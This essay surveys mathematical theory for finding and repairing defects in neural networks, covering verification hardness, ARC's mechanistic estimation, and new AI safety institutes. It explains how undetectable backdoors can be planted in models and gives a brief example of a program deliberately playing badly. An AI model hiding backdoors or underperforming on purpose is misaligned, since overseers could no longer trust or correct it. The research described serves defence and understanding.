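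### What proofs already rule out

Theoretical results suggest that some of what developers want is impossible, or at least impossible to do quickly in every case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In one common puzzle, the player must set many switches on or off so that every rule on a list is satisfied, and each rule has the form "a, b or c must be on". If on is 1 and off is 0, one neuron can check a rule:

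1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three switches is on, and 0 if all are off. For a switch that satisfies the rule by being off, the formula uses 1 − a instead of a. A network that adds up 50 such checks can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

Checking a repair for side effects is difficult for the same reason. The difference between two ReLU networks' outputs is itself the output of a ReLU network, so checking whether a repaired network ever differs from the original by more than some amount is just as hard in the worst case.

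But developers don't train networks to encode logic puzzles. Katz and colleagues themselves verified properties of experimental networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, but their program could rule out most of these without checking each one. The theorem also concerns guarantees without exceptions. If a developer will accept a good estimate of how often two networks differ, the problem is easier.

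Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately hide a defect in a network so that no efficient test will find it. If those assumptions hold, no theory can provide an efficient way to find every defect in every network.

It may still be possible to remove a defect without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, shows how to do this for tasks whose correct outputs follow a sufficiently simple mathematical rule. Suppose a network should multiply its input by 3 and does so everywhere except at 7, where it returns 0. The user wants the answer for 7 but doesn't know that the network fails there. She picks a random number, say 20, adds it to 7, and enters 27 and 20 instead. The network returns 81 and 60, and the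 difference, 21, is the right answer for 7. Both inputs look random, so they almost certainly miss a rare defect wherever it is.

This works because multiplication by 3 obeys a rule that connects different inputs. Nobody knows such a rule for photographs of bicycles. But the bicycle classifier's defect came from unrepresentative data, and nobody used cryptography to hide it, so the impossibility proof gives its developer little reason to give up.

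A third result explains some false statements by language models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 did not give that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next genuine statement has about a 20 per cent chance of giving a person's birthday that is not in the text.

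A calibrated model must therefore produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20 per cent of the time. It has no information about these dates, so it will be right about once in 365 tries, and almost a fifth of its statements about birthdays will be false. Better weights can't help, because the dates are not in the training data.

The theorem assumes that the model always names a date, as the training text does. A model that instead answered "I don't know" unless the birthday had appeared often enough in its training text could in principle avoid all these errors, but it would leave about a fifth of the questions unanswered. Developers discourage such answers if they give points only for right answers, because a guess then earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

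Kalai and Vempala's impossibility proof is still useful for repair, because it identifies the cause of a whole class of failures and suggests changing the scoring. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, makes the general point that an impossibility result may show "that a problem must be reformulated". Its three founders have experience with such results. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan worked on both results about hidden defects, and Adam Kalai co-wrote this proof.

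### Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC has the most ambitious programme for explaining individual networks. Paul Christiano, who recently returned as its executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he can give the language model GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems and measure how often it solves them, but can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He argues that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation in mathematics and physics well enough to predict it. He thinks neural networks differ only in being much more complicated.

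The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is sampling, which means running it on many random inputs. This is impractical for very rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take around 10¹⁸ runs to see one. But someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results.

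ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its "matching sampling principle", each network has an explanation, no more than a fixed number of times as long as its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does. If the algorithm has as much time as N runs of the network would take, its error should typically satisfy

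(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output) / N

The algorithm must derive its estimate from the network's structure, not by running the network and extrapolating. ARC expects this approach to beat sampling easily on trained networks, because they are highly structured.

People would not be able to read most of these explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Only the algorithm would use them. In a discussion below his post, Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly. The algorithm would never report that the program "is not trying", but it would estimate a lower chance of winning in exactly those games. Likewise, the developer of the bicycle classifier would get an estimated rate of "motorbike" errors, but no reason for them. She could compare the rate before and after a change, which might be enough.

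So far, the idea works for networks with random weights. For example, if the weighted sum of a ReLU neuron's inputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula is exact, while estimating the average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a deep network, the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve, so ARC's method passes a summary of their distribution from layer to layer, including averages, variances and some more complicated correlations.

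ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method is, in theory, faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, however, because nobody had adapted it to the hardware. It also gave usable estimates for some events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that such estimates could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss.

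In one demonstration, ARC's method estimated how much the outputs of two networks differ on average, without running either network. A developer needs this quantity for the original and repaired networks to judge a repair. ARC used the estimate to train one network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

But a network with random weights does nothing useful and has no defect to repair. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the second, much harder step. The present method ignores correlations that training can make important. ARC hopes to record which ones matter by updating the explanation along with the weights during training. In 2025 it made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights was trained. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest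 networks to its own standard, and that success on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained models, would be a huge milestone.

If the method can be made to work on large models, ARC proposes to use it to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Unlike ordinary training, which responds only to failures that occur in the training examples, this training would also respond to failures that the explanation showed were possible.

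Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than a 50 per cent chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months. These are personal guesses, but he has just chosen to lead the project, so he has little reason to make them too low.

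One reader objected that a model's weights determine what it computes but not which differences in the computation matter to people. The missing specification is a problem here too, because Christiano's estimator needs a precise question. "How often does this network mislabel bicycles at dusk?" is precise only if someone can describe the photographs that count. Christiano accepts that descriptions of real-world photographs would have to come from machine learning, so a developer would also need to know how far to trust them.

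### Is a theory possible at all?

Some researchers doubt that anyone will find a general theory of deep learning, because capable people have tried for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently discovered, in large models, many of the regularities that a theory should explain, that the field has grown much larger, and that major sciences usually take several decades to develop. The last point is a good reason to keep looking, but it hardly suggests that a breakthrough will come soon.

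They also argue that networks are hard to study because they are complex, not because anything about them is hidden. But the developer of the bicycle classifier can already see every number in the network, and she still does not know what to change.

Critics say that even a good theory of simple networks would be too far removed from language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of an entire language model will take considerable time, but argue that theories of its parts are useful before then. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for choosing settings, improved versions of gradient descent, and methods for tracing outputs to training data. Most of these help people build a model rather than repair one. Data tracing is the exception, but TRAK, a method of the kind they cite, did poorly when many documents contained the same fact.

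Another objection is that people care about what a model does, while the theory describes how its weights change during training. Simon and colleagues accept that behaviour matters. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and add a "psychology" of models to cover behaviour. A wrong answer about tax law belongs to psychology, the level furthest from learning mechanics. A developer would need interpretability research to connect these two levels, and it does not yet do so reliably.

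Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve "in the next decade", or by about 2036. The problems range from predicting the exponents of scaling laws to eliminating the need to tune settings. The list does not include repair, but solving two of the problems, how natural data is structured and how to define a network's features, might eventually help explain individual failures.

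### Tsimerman's case for mathematics

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". In September, he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He told Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems without known answers. He wants to know how to work out, from the "pile of numbers" in a network, what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

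That would help the search for causes. The institute will also develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). A reliable number would help someone decide whether to release a model, but a developer can know that a model fails once in 10,000 answers and still not know why.

The institute has US$10 million in initial funding and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Its first full semester begins in January 2027, so it has not yet produced results that could test the argument. Tsimerman treats the work as a race against AI's growing capabilities. He plans to publish ideas in lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow, and says the institute would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before it opened.

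RESI makes a related case from the history of cryptography. People used to invent ciphers, see them broken and patch them, until researchers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI. To the question of whether this approach is fast enough, RESI answers on its website that "it has to be", and adds that cryptography sometimes advanced quickly once the right people worked on the right questions.

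The comparison with cryptography may suit new systems better than existing ones. Cryptographers design a cipher so that they can prove something about it, but nobody designed the bicycle classifier's weights for that purpose. If RESI succeeds, developers may be able to replace today's networks with ones that have useful guarantees, or put them inside a safer system. Neither option would provide a way to repair the existing networks.

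### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a nearer date in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), with the goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic now runs monitors that translate activations into English, but does not yet trust them as its main defence.

Anthropic has almost certainly missed the target if "by 2027" meant the start of the year, and has about a year left if it meant the end. Either way, success will be hard to check, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems and so nobody can tell whether most of them have been detected. The target also covers only detection, so Anthropic could meet it and still not know how to repair the problems it finds.

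### Will AI speed this up?

Theoretical breakthroughs may come much sooner than the pace of human research suggests. In September, 25 Fields medallists wrote in a declaration, published in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), that language models had become able to solve major open problems in many fields. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. If a theory of repair depended on proving some famous conjecture, a developer could reasonably hope to have that theory next year.

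AI is also speeding up research on AI. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. RESI and ARC plan to rely heavily on AI, and ARC is hiring someone to lead the automation of its work.

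In April 2026, Simon and colleagues responded to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They argued that AI working alone was unlikely to "solve deep learning theory" suddenly, and that breakthroughs would more likely come from people working with it. The mathematical results of the following months seem to weaken the first claim. Simon and colleagues also argued that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can understand themselves, and faster proofs do not change that.

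However, METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and the 100 mathematical problems were all precise enough for someone to recognise a solution. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Christiano similarly worries that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, which would leave people as the bottleneck. How much AI could speed up work on a theory of repair therefore depends heavily on whether the remaining work is to prove theorems or to find out which theorems are worth proving.

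### Finding the right statement

A theorem about repair can be true and useless. Suppose that the bicycle classifier takes colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so that each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. It labels one picture, a, "motorbike". The developer adds neurons that calculate S, the total difference between a new picture's numbers and those of a, followed by one more neuron that outputs

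ReLU(1 − S/h)

This equals 1 for the picture a and 0 for every picture that differs from a by at least h in total. Computing the sum S takes two ReLU neurons per number, so the whole addition, including the final neuron, needs 6,145 neurons. If the final neuron adds enough to the score for "bicycle", the network classifies a correctly, and its output does not change for any picture that differs from a by at least h.

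The developer has now proved that she can repair any single failure with almost no side effects, but her repair only makes the network memorise one picture and leaves the defect in place. A useful theorem would have to specify which other photographs trigger the same defect, and nobody has found a way to express that mathematically.

ARC had a similar experience with its own conjecture, whose first version required only a short explanation from which an algorithm could estimate a network's average output. An "explanation" that just stated the average would have met this requirement. An AI system asked to prove that version might have done so at once without teaching anyone anything about neural networks. ARC therefore changed the conjecture so that one explanation must help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. The new version still depends on the word "mechanistic", which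 ARC has not formally defined.

A better statement of the problem also led ARC to its results on random networks. ARC published the basic method in 2022, but found the details that made it accurate only after deciding that the goal was to beat sampling. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a similar case in pure mathematics, where one of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. He quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

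AI may also become good at finding statements to prove. The recent mathematical results are not enough to tell, because people had usually posed the problems first. An AI system could at least test proposed definitions quickly, for instance by looking for trivial proofs like the one that defeated ARC's first version. RESI plans to use AI this way.

For now, AI is more likely to speed up the parts of deep learning theory where answers can already be checked. One is calculating the exponent of a scaling law before anyone trains the models, which an experiment can then check. Another is ARC's comparison with sampling. There is no such check for what else should change when a network stops labelling one bicycle as a motorbike, so even very fast progress on the other problems could leave this question open.
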